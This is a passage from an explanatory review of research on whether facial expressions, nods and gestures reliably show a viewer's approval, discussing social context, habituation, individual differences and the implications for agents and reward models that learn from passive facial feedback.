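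The dispute continues, partly because the two sides set different standards. A 2021 article by Sheldon and colleagues argued that Duchenne smiles reliably signal positive emotion. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, a reply to it, applies a demanding test, concluding that no single experiment unanimously supports the idea that these smiles indicate only felt pleasure. Girard's data are consistent with the weaker claim that Duchenne smiles are somewhat more common when people feel good, but that would not be enough for a camera to tell real approval from politeness.

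### Lowered brows, nods and still faces

A lowered brow can show disapproval, and in the laboratory the frowning muscle follows unpleasant feelings fairly well. But the review *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections* also lists confusion, concentration, scepticism, pain, physical effort and even triumph among the states that lower the brow.

Mental effort is the hardest of these to rule out. *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks* suggests that the frowning muscle may respond to effort partly because hard work can be unpleasant or make people anxious. In that case, the frown reflects displeasure with the difficulty of the task, not with the agent. The muscle also reacts when people make mistakes themselves.

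*Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening* describes earlier experiments in which activity in the frowning muscle rose the longer people worked on visual or listening tasks, especially as the tasks got harder. In a long session, a system that counts frowns as disapproval could therefore record growing disapproval of an agent's work when the viewer is only getting tired.

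A nod can mean "yes", but listeners also nod to show that they are following and that the speaker should go on, a signal linguists call a backchannel. A user who nods through a robot's explanation of how to descale a kettle may still think the explanation is bad. A nod while the robot is speaking is probably a backchannel, while a nod after a direct question is more likely to be an answer, though a nod does not mean "yes" in every country. When the robot works silently, there is no speaker to encourage, but a viewer may still nod because a blunder confirmed what they had expected.

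A person who stays still may be content, bored or deeply absorbed. Many good feelings don't involve much smiling, so a missing smile need not be a sign of even mild disapproval of the agent. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, asked 163 Dutch speakers to recount events in which they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The participants then picked out the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly. Smiling was a distinctive feature of only eight of the emotions. Nine others had different markers, such as a turn of the head for interest, and five, including admiration, had no distinctive facial movement.

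Admiration is perhaps the closest of the 22 emotions to approval of someone's work. The result means that a program would have little to detect admiration by. It does not mean that admiring people kept still, because the researchers were looking for movements that were more typical of one emotion than of the others. A program that treated a turned head as a sign of lost attention could also label interest as boredom.

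### Faces at moments of victory and defeat

Facial expressions can be ambiguous even when feelings are strong. In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions*, Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point and asked them to rate how positive or negative each player's expression was. Raters who saw the body, with or without the face, could tell winners from losers, but those who saw only the face rated both groups as equally negative.

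The researchers also pasted winners' faces onto losers' bodies and vice versa. People's judgments mostly followed the body, although they thought they were reading the face. According to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), 53% of the participants who saw whole pictures said they had relied on the face. In another group, who only heard descriptions of the pictures, 80% said they would rely on the face alone and nobody chose the body alone.

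The faces may have differed even though people could not tell them apart. In *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?* (Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues, 2015), trained FACS coders examined 176 of the tennis faces, half of them winners, without knowing who had won.

| Movement | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Smile (AU12) | 27.3% | 10.2% |
| Mouth stretched open (AU27) | 53.4% | 31.8% |
| Cheeks raised, eyes narrowed (AU6) | 52.3% | 39.8% |
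| Brow lowered (AU4) | 45.5% | 36.4% |

Only the differences in smiling and mouth opening were statistically significant. Using these two movements together, 65% of the faces could be classified correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Lowered brows (AU4) were, if anything, more common among the winners, so a program that treated them as displeasure would have labelled winners as displeased more often than losers.

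The researchers then told one group of human raters, correctly, that more expressive faces were more likely to come from positive situations, and told another group the reverse. Neither hint made any difference. The two groups' average ratings of individual faces were almost identical, with correlations of .93 and .95, and neither group could tell winners from losers. A program can therefore find information in a face that people miss, though here it did not find much.

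The finding about bodies has held up. FORRT's *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful 2018 replication that again found a difference in ratings between winning and losing bodies. Five experiments from 2026 reproduced the original pattern for valence ratings but had mixed results overall. It is less certain how far results from photographs of athletes apply to ordinary viewers. A photograph doesn't show how an expression develops, as video would, and few agents provoke feelings that strong. Still, a webcam view cropped tightly to the face leaves out posture, which the raters found most useful.

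### What the reaction is about

Even when observers identify a feeling correctly, they still have to work out what caused it. *Context2* (Candon and Vázquez) describes a robot that helps someone cook. If the person smiles just after the robot hands over a spoon, they are probably pleased with the help. If the robot has only stood and watched, the same smile may mean they feel awkward about being watched. People also often smile or laugh when a robot does something unexpected, which includes many of its failures.

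Matching a reaction to its cause is harder when the person is taking part rather than watching. Candon and Vázquez recorded 194 people playing Space Invaders alongside a software co-player, which sometimes came over to shoot enemies on the human's side of the screen. A player who grimaces may be annoyed with the co-player, or may have just lost a ship by their own mistake. The researchers tried to predict whether each player preferred a co-player that helped early, one that helped late, or neither. They started with survey answers and added different combinations of nonverbal reactions (facial and body movement), demographic information and the game log. For each of the four learning methods, the best combination included nonverbal reactions and at least one other kind of added information. Every model also used the survey answers, so we can't tell from this experiment how well the reactions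 would have done without them.

A feeling can also outlast its cause. Two of the students in Hoque and colleagues' study were still so frustrated by the web form that they were reluctant to tell a funny story afterwards. If an agent had been performing for them then, they would have scowled because of the form, not the performance. A companion's joke or a passing thought can also cause an expression unrelated to what the agent did, and neither appears in the agent's log of its own actions.

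Timing also makes reactions harder to interpret, because they can come late or even before the event. Suppose an agent makes one move per second, and a wince may be a reaction to any move from three seconds earlier to one second later. Each wince then has five candidate moves. Blaming the latest one will often be wrong, and dividing the blame equally puts four-fifths of it on moves the person wasn't reacting to.

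### How far one smile should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the update when a reader sees an ambiguous cue. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25:

odds of approval after a smile = odds before × (rate of smiling when the viewer approves ÷ rate of smiling when the viewer disapproves)

The tennis players smiled after 27.3% of the points they won and 10.2% of the points they lost, so a smile was about 2.7 times as likely after a win. If winning a point stands in for an event the person approves of, a smile would raise a 50% probability of approval to 73%. If the probability started at 20%, perhaps because the agent had been crashing all morning, the same smile would raise it only to 40%, and disapproval would still be more likely.

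The meaning of a smile depends only on the ratio of the two rates. The first row of the table uses the tennis rates, and the other rows use hypothetical ones. Every row starts from a belief of 50%.

| Case | Smiles when approving | Smiles when disapproving | Ratio | Belief after a smile | Belief after no smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis players | 27.3% | 10.2% | 2.7 | 73% | 45% |
| Viewer who seldom smiles | 2.7% | 1% | 2.7 | 73% | 50% |
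| Viewer who smiles a lot | 82% | 31% | 2.6 | 73% | 21% |
| Viewer being polite to a host | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| Viewer watching comic crashes | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 33% | 57% |

A smile is equally informative from each of the first three viewers, but a missing smile is much more informative from the viewer who smiles a lot.

Repeated smiles strengthen the evidence only if they are independent. Two independent smiles at the tennis ratio would together multiply the odds by about 7, raising the belief from 50% to 88%. One long grin that spans two of the agent's moves should count once.

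The setting can change both rates, so a ratio measured in one place may be badly wrong in another. In the form-filling experiment, about 10% of the actors smiled while acting frustrated, whereas about 90% of the really frustrated students smiled. If we assume for simplicity that everyone smiles when delighted, the ratio is 10 for the actors and 1.1 for the students. A developer who was 50% sure that a user was delighted would, on seeing a smile, become 91% sure using the actors' ratio but only 53% sure using the students'. In Robotaxi, smiles were not specific to either good or bad events, so a smile should have left an observer's belief about where it was. When the crashes are funny, as in the last row of the table, a smile makes approval less likely.

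## How being alone, being watched and growing used to an agent change expression

Bowlers see the result of a roll with their backs to their friends and then turn round, so researchers can compare their expressions before and after they face company. In *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, Kraut and Johnston (1979) observed 1,793 balls and found that bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after knocking down all the pins. In a second study of 166 balls, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins and often smiled while facing their friends. Even after a strike or a spare, only 4% smiled before turning round, compared with 42% afterwards, according to *The Psychology of Smiling*, from allaboutpsychology. Someone who saw only the bowlers' faces as they watched the pins would therefore underestimate how many were pleased.

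Some of the 42% may have been late reactions to the score, since a smile takes a moment to form. But Kraut and Johnston found a similar pattern among 663 pedestrians, who smiled much more when they were talking to someone and only slightly more in nice weather than in bad. Fans at a hockey game, however, smiled both when they were chatting and when things went well for their team (3,726 faces observed). Kraut writes in *Why Bowlers Smile* that other researchers have replicated the work several times.

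### Watching a comedy tape alone or with a friend

Observing bowlers cannot show how happy each of them was. Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, measured both smiling and happiness in 64 students, half of them men. They watched the same 13-minute tape of babies playing, a dog with a flower, sea otters and a Steve Martin comedy sketch.

Sixteen students came alone and watched the tape alone. The other 48 each brought a friend of the same sex, and Fridlund divided them into three groups of 16. In one group, the friend left, supposedly to take psychological tests. In another, the friend left, supposedly to watch the same tape in an identical room down the hall. In the last group, the two friends sat side by side and were told not to talk or look at each other.

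Electrodes recorded the smile muscle on both sides of the face, and another electrode recorded the frowning muscle. To keep the students from thinking about their faces, Fridlund told them that the electrodes picked up brain waves and added dummy ones on the head and hand. None of the students guessed that the experiment was about the effect of company. After watching the tape, they marked how happy they had felt on a scale from 0 to 100. The muscle readings below are in microvolts, converted back from Fridlund's logarithmic scale.

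| Viewing condition | Left smile muscle | Right smile muscle | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no friend involved | 15 | 20 | 58 |
| Alone, friend supposedly taking tests | 18 | 20 | 61 |
| Alone, friend supposedly watching the same tape | 27 | 26 | 54 |
| Beside a friend | 27 | 27 | 65 |

The lower readings correspond to weak but visible smiles and the higher ones to moderate or strong smiles. Students who were alone in the room but believed that a friend was watching the same tape elsewhere smiled about as much as those sitting beside a friend, even though they reported the least happiness of the four groups (the differences in happiness were not statistically significant). It is less clear that what the friend was supposedly doing mattered, because the difference between the two groups with an absent friend could easily have arisen by chance.

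Fridlund's test statistics imply that the viewing condition accounted for about 16% of the variation in smile-muscle activity. Happiness accounted for about 5%, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Happiness may still be related to smiling. With a sample of 64, a true correlation of .30, the average in the meta-analyses by Durán and Fernández-Dols, would fall short of statistical significance about a third of the time. Fridlund also compared different people, whose muscles and use of the rating scale differ, and had only one rating from each for the whole tape. When Mauss and colleagues followed each viewer from moment to moment, smiling and amusement rose and fell together. Both results could be right if company affects how much a person smiles overall and amusement affects when they smile.

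Fridlund also described the experiment to 24 psychology undergraduates and five graduate students who specialized in faces and emotion, and asked them to predict the results. Both groups expected happier people to smile more, and underestimated the effect of an absent friend. The graduate students predicted a correlation of .94 between smiling and happiness for people who came alone and about zero for people sitting beside a friend. In the experiment, the correlation was weak in every group and, if anything, strongest for people beside a friend.

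### Display rules and social tools

Some of the graduate students based their predictions on display rules. On this account, an event causes a feeling, which automatically starts an expression. A learned rule then leads the person to tone the expression down, exaggerate it or cover it with a different one, as when a waiter smiles at a rude customer. These rules differ between countries and between jobs. *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) calls the ones specific to jobs professional display rules. Someone alone has nobody to adjust their expression for, so their face should match their feeling more closely than it would in company.

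The rival account treats facial displays as flexible "tools for social influence" (Young, 2018, *A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays*). On this view, a bowler smiles to share a strike with friends, and their presence need not have altered an earlier, more honest smile. People who smile alone may be smiling at someone they have in mind, just as they may scowl while remembering telling off a child.

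If display rules modify a real expression of feeling, an observer who knew the rules could try to correct for them when judging approval from a face, and recording people alone would avoid most of the problem. If expressions are instead social tools, even a person alone has a smaller or imaginary audience, so no setting gives a pure measure of feeling.

Fridlund argued that display rules cannot easily explain why people smile alone. The main experiment offered as evidence for such rules treated solitary viewers' expressions as unmodified, so its supporters could not also claim that people keep following these rules when alone. Fridlund's own account explains solitary smiles too easily, because a defender can always suppose an imaginary audience. He accepted that nobody can rule one out completely, but replied that experimenters can make a situation more or less social and check whether smiling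 changes. He also acknowledged that feeling might have contributed equally to smiling in all four groups, since they were about equally happy. Testing that requires an experiment that varies both feeling and company.

Jakobs, Manstead and Fischer (1999), in *Social motives and emotional feelings as determinants of facial displays*, showed people two film clips, one more enjoyable than the other. Pairs of friends did the same task or different tasks, in the same room or in different rooms, and a control group took part alone. Both feelings and social motives affected facial movement. Hess, Banse and Kappas (1995), in *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State*, varied how funny the comedy was, how social the setting was, and whether the other person was a friend or a stranger. With friends, people's expressions depended on both the comedy and the setting.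 With strangers, the pattern was more complicated. These results contradict both the claim that expression depends only on feeling and the claim that it depends only on company.

Another person's presence may also affect pleasant and unpleasant expressions differently. In a 2002 experiment by Lee and Wagner, people talked about good and bad experiences, either alone or with a stranger present. With the stranger there, they showed more positive expression when describing good experiences and less negative expression when describing bad ones. This fits a display rule against showing negative feelings to strangers. An observer that didn't account for the stranger's presence would overestimate how positive these people felt.

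### The mouth, the brow and the hands

In *Impact of social context on human facial and gestural emotion expressions*, Heesen, Szenteczki and colleagues (2024) studied the rest of the face as well as the smile. They filmed 80 students in the UK, 74 of them women, through the students' own webcams as each watched four amusing, four frightening and four neutral film scenes. Half were alone, and the others sat less than 60 cm from a friend, relative or partner. OpenFace software estimated the intensity of 18 facial action units.

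Overall facial movement was slightly greater in company, but the evidence was too weak to show that company generally increases it. Average intensity was very low in both groups. On a scale from 0 to 5, it was 0.30 in company and 0.27 alone for amusing scenes, 0.25 and 0.22 for frightening ones, and 0.20 and 0.18 for neutral ones.

Brief, strong reactions barely change these averages, because each average covers all 18 action units and the whole scene. If someone raised their lip corners at full intensity for ten seconds of a two-minute scene and otherwise kept their face still, the average would be 0.02. The gap between the two groups was therefore equivalent to about one such smile per scene. A developer who averages all facial movement over a whole session could miss most of the viewer's reactions.

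Company had clearer effects on particular parts of the face. Students with a companion raised their lip corners and cheeks more and parted their lips more, but they also pulled their lip corners down more, so they were not simply smiling more. Brow and eyelid movements mostly did not differ, except that students blinked more when alone. Fridlund had also found no clear effect of company on the frowning muscle. Company may affect the mouth more because people have finer control over it. The brow may therefore be easier to compare between settings. However, it also responds to mental effort, and in Fridlund's experiment its activity was at or below the level an observer could see.

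Students also made more hand gestures when they watched with a companion. They made at least one gesture in 29% of amusing scenes with a companion and 17% alone. For frightening scenes, the figures were 35% and 19%. The evidence was only just strong enough to rule out no difference. Many of these gestures covered the mouth or eyes, so a companion can make a viewer more expressive but also make their face harder to record.

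Heesen and colleagues found no sign that having company affected reactions to amusing scenes differently from reactions to frightening ones. They suggest that Lee and Wagner's result may have depended on the other person being a stranger, whereas the students in their own study chose a companion they knew.

The students in the "alone" group knew that the researchers were filming them. The experimenter had promised not to monitor them during the films and stayed on the call with her microphone and camera off. The experiment therefore compared being filmed alone with being filmed beside someone. If being recorded affected both groups as an audience would, the measured effect of a companion would be smaller than the difference between company and real privacy.

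### Smiling along with a companion

A person watching with someone else can also copy that person's expressions. *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity* (Hietanen, Kylliäinen and Peltola, 2019) summarizes earlier experiments in which people's smile muscles began to respond within 300 to 400 milliseconds of seeing a smile. In one of those experiments, people could not suppress such responses even when told not to react. The students in the experiment by Heesen and colleagues looked directly at their companions in only 15% of scenes, but could also see them from the corner of an eye.

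Copying cannot explain all the extra smiling in company. In Fridlund's study, students who believed a friend was watching elsewhere had nobody to copy, yet they smiled as much as students sitting beside a friend.

In passive feedback, two people laughing on the same sofa should not automatically count as two signs of approval. If the second person laughed only because the first did, their laughter is no more evidence of approval than one person's.

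### Whether a machine counts as an audience

Fridlund lists talking to pets, houseplants and errant golf balls among the ways people can be social while alone. A robot with a face seems easier to treat as a companion than a golf ball, but people may not react to it as they would to another person.

Hietanen and colleagues isolated the effect of believing that one is being watched. 44 students sat facing a live model through a panel that turned clear for five seconds at a time. The model either smiled or kept a neutral face. For half of the trials, the experimenters convinced the students that a half-silvered mirror kept the model from seeing them. The mirror was really transparent plexiglass, so the students saw the same thing in both conditions.

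The students' smile muscles responded more to a smiling model than to a neutral one, and this difference was about twice as large when students believed the model could see them (0.64 standardized units, against 0.32). The response to the smile itself hardly changed. Instead, the students seemed to relax the smile muscle when a neutral model could see them, and the researchers suggest that they were avoiding a smile that nobody would return. Being watched can therefore reduce smiling as well as increase it. However, the effect on the smile muscle appeared only in students who began with the condition in which the model could see them, and the watcher was a person rather than a machine.

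Some people treat robots as social partners. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), software detected a happy expression at the start of 21 conversations with a robot and 22 with an unfamiliar person. The robot was expressive, so people may have been returning its expression. *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of people taking turns with a robot called Epi, describes one participant who looked sadly at the robot when it failed to pick up a ball. Another smiled or laughed awkwardly, and a third sat very still with a tense face.

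A robot's listening signals also affect people's facial expressions. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), the median score for facial engagement was about 44 when the robot gave listening signals and 17 when it did not. In *Alleviating Interview Stress* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 people took a mock job interview with a Nao robot. An interviewer that actively gave listening signals drew more non-neutral expressions, but also more signs of anxiety and tension. If a developer makes a robot more responsive, people may therefore become more expressive without showing more approval.

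*Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) provides the most direct evidence that people express less in front of a robot than in front of another person. It examined 578 situations in which a robot made an error or behaved in a socially odd way, such as repeatedly asking for directions that someone had already given. The table shows the average number of reactions per situation.

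| Reaction | Experimenter visible | Experimenter not visible | In a group | Single user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Audible laugh | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Head tilt | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Nodding also fell from 0.08 to 0.02 per situation when the experimenter was out of sight, while eyebrow raising increased from 0.06 to 0.14. Giuliani and colleagues infer that people did not expect the robot to understand signals that another person would.

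These comparisons mix different robots and tasks. In the experiment with a hidden experimenter, people worked one-to-one with a robot to assemble wooden toy parts, so they had something else to look at. Most of the other videos showed a robot bartender, with an experimenter in view and often a group of customers. Some of the difference in laughter may come from the bar setting.

One bar customer's reactions are harder to attribute to the task. While the robot repeatedly failed to understand another customer's order, this customer kept smiling, sometimes laughed, and looked back and forth between the two. The customer stopped smiling as soon as the experimenter announced that the system had an error, although the robot kept asking for the order. The customer now knew that this was a malfunction, and there was no longer an awkward conversation to watch.

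All the reactions in the table occurred during problems with the robot, so many of the extra smiles in company would be false signs of approval. Having another person in the room can therefore add errors as well as useful signals. The effect of being alone with a webcam or a program that has no face is less clear. The robot studies do not settle this, because robots look at people and talk to them, and the students filmed by Heesen and colleagues knew that researchers would analyse the recordings.

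### Growing used to an agent

People's reactions can also change when they have seen the same thing before. In the Space Invaders dataset by Candon and colleagues, 72 people each played six games with the Nao robot. The researchers added up the estimated activity of the players' facial action units whenever the robot's spaceship crossed to their side of the screen to help. This total measures expressivity but does not separate smiles from frowns.

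Players were more expressive during every visit in the third and fourth games than during the visits in the fifth and sixth. But the robot's strategy had also changed. It made no visits in the first two games, three in each of the next two, and one in each of the last two, after destroying all the enemies on its own side. Players may have reacted less because they were used to the robot, or because help at the end of a game was less surprising or less useful. Every player met the strategies in the same order, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of time and strategy.

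Comparing two games in which the robot used the same strategy gives somewhat better evidence. Players were more expressive during the first visit of the third game than during the third visit of the fourth, but these visits still came at different stages of a game.

In their second dataset, a small robot photographer called Shutter took six pictures of each of 40 people. Before each picture it performed four actions, such as telling a joke, asking the person to smile or turning its face away. Across all 24 actions, people became less expressive on all four summary measures the researchers tried. The declines were slight, and the number of actions a person had already seen explained little of the variation in expression.

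Within each series of four actions, however, expressivity generally rose as the photograph approached, perhaps because people were preparing to pose. A system that compared only the first and last actions before one photograph would have inferred that people were warming to the robot, even though expressivity fell slightly over the whole session.

The Space Invaders sessions lasted about 35 minutes and the photography sessions 45 minutes to an hour, too short to show whether expressions keep fading over months with a household robot, level off after the first day or recover when the robot does something new. Still, Candon and colleagues give some reason to expect muted reactions later in a session, and they recommend that models account for the history of an interaction.

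### Recording people who watch alone

People watching alone will often smile less, which gives a system less data to learn from and can also mislead it if it compares people in different settings. Suppose viewers smile at 8% of the moves they like and 4% of those they dislike when alone, and at 40% and 20% in company. In both settings, a smile is twice as likely after a liked move. But if one agent makes only moves that viewers like, in front of people watching alone, and another makes only moves that viewers dislike, in front of groups, the second agent will get two and a half times as many smiles per move, and a reward model trained on raw smile rates would score it higher.

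The simplest protection is to record who was present and compare reactions only within the same setting. A webcam pointed at one user may miss a friend on the other side of the desk, so the system may have to ask whether anyone else is there. It should also record when it could not see the user's face. Heesen and colleagues analysed 80 participants and excluded another 17, about nine of whom were excluded because their faces were not visible enough. A program that recorded such gaps as neutral reactions would wrongly count users as indifferent when the camera was badly placed.

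People recorded alone have no companion to smile for, but their expressions do not necessarily show what they feel. Fridlund found that smiling was no more closely linked to happiness among viewers who were alone than among those with company. A user who knows about the camera may also still react with its owners in mind. Hiding the camera would prevent this, but the user could not then consent to being recorded.

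A fall in smiling over a long session is also ambiguous, because the agent may have got worse or the user may have got used to it. If the agent was changing its behaviour at the same time, as it would while learning, faces alone may not show which happened. Occasional explicit ratings would help to separate the two, as would repeating an earlier behaviour. If a repeated joke gets a smaller smile but the same rating, that is evidence that the user's expression has changed rather than their approval, and the system can use it to correct for drift.

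## How individuals differ in what they show

Two viewers who like a move equally can look quite different while watching it. One grins immediately, while the other, whose mouth turns down at rest, tilts her head two seconds later. People differ in resting level (how stern or cheerful the face looks when nothing is happening), range (how far the face moves), mapping (which movements go with approval) and timing (how soon a reaction begins and how long it lasts).

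### Four differences and the errors they cause

A simple model of one movement, such as the raising of the lip corners, includes all four:

movement now = resting level + slope × evaluation of what happened *d* seconds ago

The size of the slope is the person's range for that movement, its sign is part of the mapping, and the delay *d* is part of their timing. The sign is positive for someone who smiles at what they like and negative for someone who smiles mainly out of embarrassment when things go wrong. If the slope is zero, the movement carries no information about that person's approval, although another movement might.

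Suppose developers fit a program to an average viewer, whose lip corners sit at 1 on a scale from 0 to 5 when the viewer feels neutral and rise by half a point for each point of approval. To estimate approval, the program subtracts 1 from the reading and doubles the result. Each hypothetical viewer below sees a move they feel neutral about, then one they like by one point, then one they dislike by one point.

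| Viewer | Lip corners at the liked move | Lip corners at the disliked move | Program's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| Cheerful resting face | 2.0 | 1.0 | +2 and 0 |
| Small range | 1.05 | 0.95 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Smiles when things go wrong | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 and +1 |
| Reacts one move late | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 and +1 |

The program overrates the cheerful viewer's approval by a point every time. It still ranks the two moves correctly, but an agent that happened to perform for cheerful people would look better than one that performed for stern people.

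A small range also preserves the order, but the tracker's measurement error can easily hide differences of a tenth of a point. Range causes another problem when developers average over viewers, because people who move more count for more. If one viewer likes a move that nine others dislike just as strongly, but shows ten times as much movement as each of them, the average reaction is slightly favourable.

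The wrong mapping is the most harmful error because the program classifies dislike as liking, and extra recordings only increase its confidence in that result. When a reaction comes late, the program identifies the feeling correctly but assigns it to the wrong move.

### Habits of the face

These differences matter for passive feedback only if they last. *Personal Nonverbal Repertoires in facial displays and their relation to individual differences* (2021) tested whether they carry over from one setting to another. In the study, 110 Dutch adults answered questions both alone in a room with a screen and face to face with an interviewer. Coders reviewed ten minutes of video per person, and the researchers compared how often each person made 12 common movements in the two settings. People who made a movement often when alone usually also made it often in the interview, with an average correlation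 of .69.

The researchers square this correlation and conclude that a person's behaviour in one setting predicts 47% of the variation in the other. The unsquared correlation also estimates the share of variation that comes from lasting habits, if each recording reflects a habit plus something specific to the occasion and people vary equally in both settings. On those assumptions, consistent personal differences account for about 69% of the variation between people in how often they made a movement, and the setting, chance and coding errors account for the other 31%. Both recordings came from the same visit, so the 69% may include the effects of that day's mood or tiredness.

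Some of the habits resemble reactions that a program might look for. People whose eyelids often drooped, which could look like boredom, tended to describe themselves as yielding with others (*r* = .31). People who smiled often tended to be more extraverted (*r* = .26). Both correlations are too weak for a personality questionnaire to replace a recording of the person's face.

There is also evidence that individual differences are stable over longer periods. Schmidt and Cohn (2001), in *Dynamics of facial expression*, measured 195 spontaneous smiles from 95 people. Individuals differed consistently in the movements that accompanied their smiles and, across two sessions a year apart, in how active the smile muscle was.

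Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024), in *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, used automated coding of video calls and found that expressivity varied considerably from person to person, but little between situations, conversation partners or times. In one part of the study, 52 people each chatted with a researcher posing as another participant, who later proposed an unfair split of a reward. The study also analysed unstructured video calls by 1,315 other people.

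This is compatible with the finding that people smile more in company. Everyone in these calls was talking to somebody, so the study did not compare company with solitude. The people who smile most when alone may still smile most in company, even if company makes everyone smile more.

Facial habits can be distinctive enough to identify a person. Cohn, Schmidt and colleagues (2002), in *Individual differences in facial expression*, recognized people from their facial behaviour alone about as well as a commercial face-recognition system did. They argue that an observer or a computer needs to know what is normal for a person to interpret that person's face accurately. Their result also makes the problem with familiar-person tests worse, because a program may still identify a viewer from the action units alone, even if developers remove every trace of the viewer's appearance.

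The evidence on timing is less complete. In *Signal characteristics of spontaneous facial expressions*, Schmidt, Cohn and Tian (2003) tracked one smile from each of 49 people who watched a comedy routine alone and 15 who were being interviewed. The lip corners took an average of 0.52 seconds to rise in the first group (standard deviation 0.31) and 0.67 seconds in the second (0.24). Because each person contributed only one smile, the spread could reflect lasting differences between people, variation among each person's own smiles, or both. These figures also describe how long a smile took to form, not how long after the joke it began.

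The same study gives an idea of how much people differ in range and mapping. Of 68 people considered for the comedy group, 17 did not smile at all after the first joke. Seven of those who did smile also tensed the chin or pulled the lip corners down as the smile formed. The researchers suggest that such dampening movements may be a regular part of some people's smiles. If so, a program that treated them as a sign of suppressed amusement would consistently underestimate those people's enjoyment.

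A person can have stable habits of movement without having a stable way of showing approval. For example, someone may raise their eyebrows often for years, but no more often at things they like. To establish how a particular person shows approval, researchers need to observe that person at many moments, each with a separate report of what the person thought. This is harder than measuring the person's resting level or range of movement, which requires only a recording.

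### Who gives the most feedback

Kavanagh and colleagues found that more expressive people were more agreeable and, in the larger dataset, also more extraverted and more neurotic. In *Spontaneous facial expressivity predicts real-world social network size and richness*, Kavanagh, Balabanova and colleagues recorded social interactions in five studies with 1,039 people and found that more expressive people had larger social networks. A system that learned mainly from strong reactions would therefore learn disproportionately from sociable people.

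That matters more if sociable people like different things from everyone else, and they may. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) give further results from the Space Invaders experiment with a software co-player in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*. Extraversion, emotional stability and self-rated negative expressivity were among the five most useful of 20 personal characteristics for predicting which style of help each player preferred. The evidence is weak, because even the most useful characteristic, how often someone played video games, contributed little to the final model. But it suggests that developers should not assume that expressivity and preference are unrelated.

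In the same experiment, large differences between people may have made one of the four learning methods less accurate. This method, *k*-nearest neighbours, makes a prediction for a new player from the most similar players in the training data. Adding facial and head movements to survey answers lowered its F1 score from .50 to .47, while the other three methods improved. Candon and colleagues suspect that players with unusual reactions caused the drop, although the large number of added measurements could also explain it.

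### Expressivity and being understood

Psychologists have used "expressiveness" to mean both the skill of posing an emotion on cue and a person's natural style. Riggio (2002) describes a view in which expressiveness includes both posed and spontaneous expression and is distinct from extraversion. Spontaneous expression matters most for passive feedback.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ross Buck developed a way to measure how clearly people show their feelings without meaning to. A "sender" looked at emotionally charged slides, such as pleasant scenes or injuries, while a hidden camera filmed their face. Observers watched the film without sound and guessed what kind of slide the sender was seeing and how pleasant the sender found it. Buck compared the guesses about pleasantness with the sender's own ratings. The method therefore measures how accurately others can read a person's feelings,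 rather than how expressive the person is. Some senders were much easier to read than others, and women were on average easier to read than men.

A questionnaire is a much cheaper way to measure expressivity. James Gross and Oliver John developed the 16-item Berkeley Expressivity Questionnaire, which asks people how visible their positive and negative emotions are and how strong their emotional impulses are. In later work, they treated expressivity as a general trait with several distinct parts, and examined how these parts related to people's expression among peers and their ability to pose emotions in the laboratory.

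Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, compared questionnaire scores with behaviour. They filmed people describing positive and negative events from their own lives, and trained coders watched the clips without sound and rated the intensity of the nonverbal expression. The questionnaire predicted this intensity fairly well when people talked about negative events (*r* = .57), but not when they talked about positive ones (*r* = .01). The researchers suggest that social norms lead almost everyone to smile while telling a happy story, but that expressive people are less inclined to hide distress.

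The analysis covered only 11 speakers. With so few people, a conventional 95% interval for a correlation of .57 runs from about −.05 to .87, so the size of the link is very uncertain. The difference between positive and negative events has some independent support, since Zaki and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2000 experiment with emotional films. If the difference also holds for reactions to agents, a low questionnaire score would be a reason to give less weight to a missing frown, but would not help much in interpreting a smile.

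An earlier analysis of the same recordings, *It Takes Two* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2008), tested whether expressive people are easier to understand. The speakers watched their own videos and used a sliding scale to rate how they had felt at each moment. Another 33 people, the perceivers, each watched 20 clips with sound and continuously rated how they thought the speaker felt. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the two series of ratings. It averaged .47 but ranged from −.82 to .99 across the 660 combinations of perceiver and clip.

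Perceivers who said they readily shared other people's emotions were no more accurate overall than other perceivers (*r* = .04). The speaker's expressivity mattered more (*r* = .21), but it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Expressive speakers did not report noticeably stronger feelings, so they seem to have been easier to read because of how they communicated.

In the statistical model, a perceiver's empathy predicted higher accuracy for the most expressive speakers (a slope of 0.14) but had no relation to accuracy for the least expressive ones (−0.02). Zaki and colleagues suggest that empathic people may be good at picking up rapid changes in feeling, which only expressive people make visible. A better face-reading program could likewise improve results mostly for users who were already easy to read.

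Perceivers could partly read even the least expressive quarter of speakers, with an average accuracy of .34. The speakers' words probably helped. In the 2009 experiment, average accuracy across all speakers was .31 for perceivers who could only hear them and .21 for perceivers who could only see them. A quiet person who says little to an agent may therefore be considerably harder to read than the least expressive speakers were.

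### The faces people choose for an emotion

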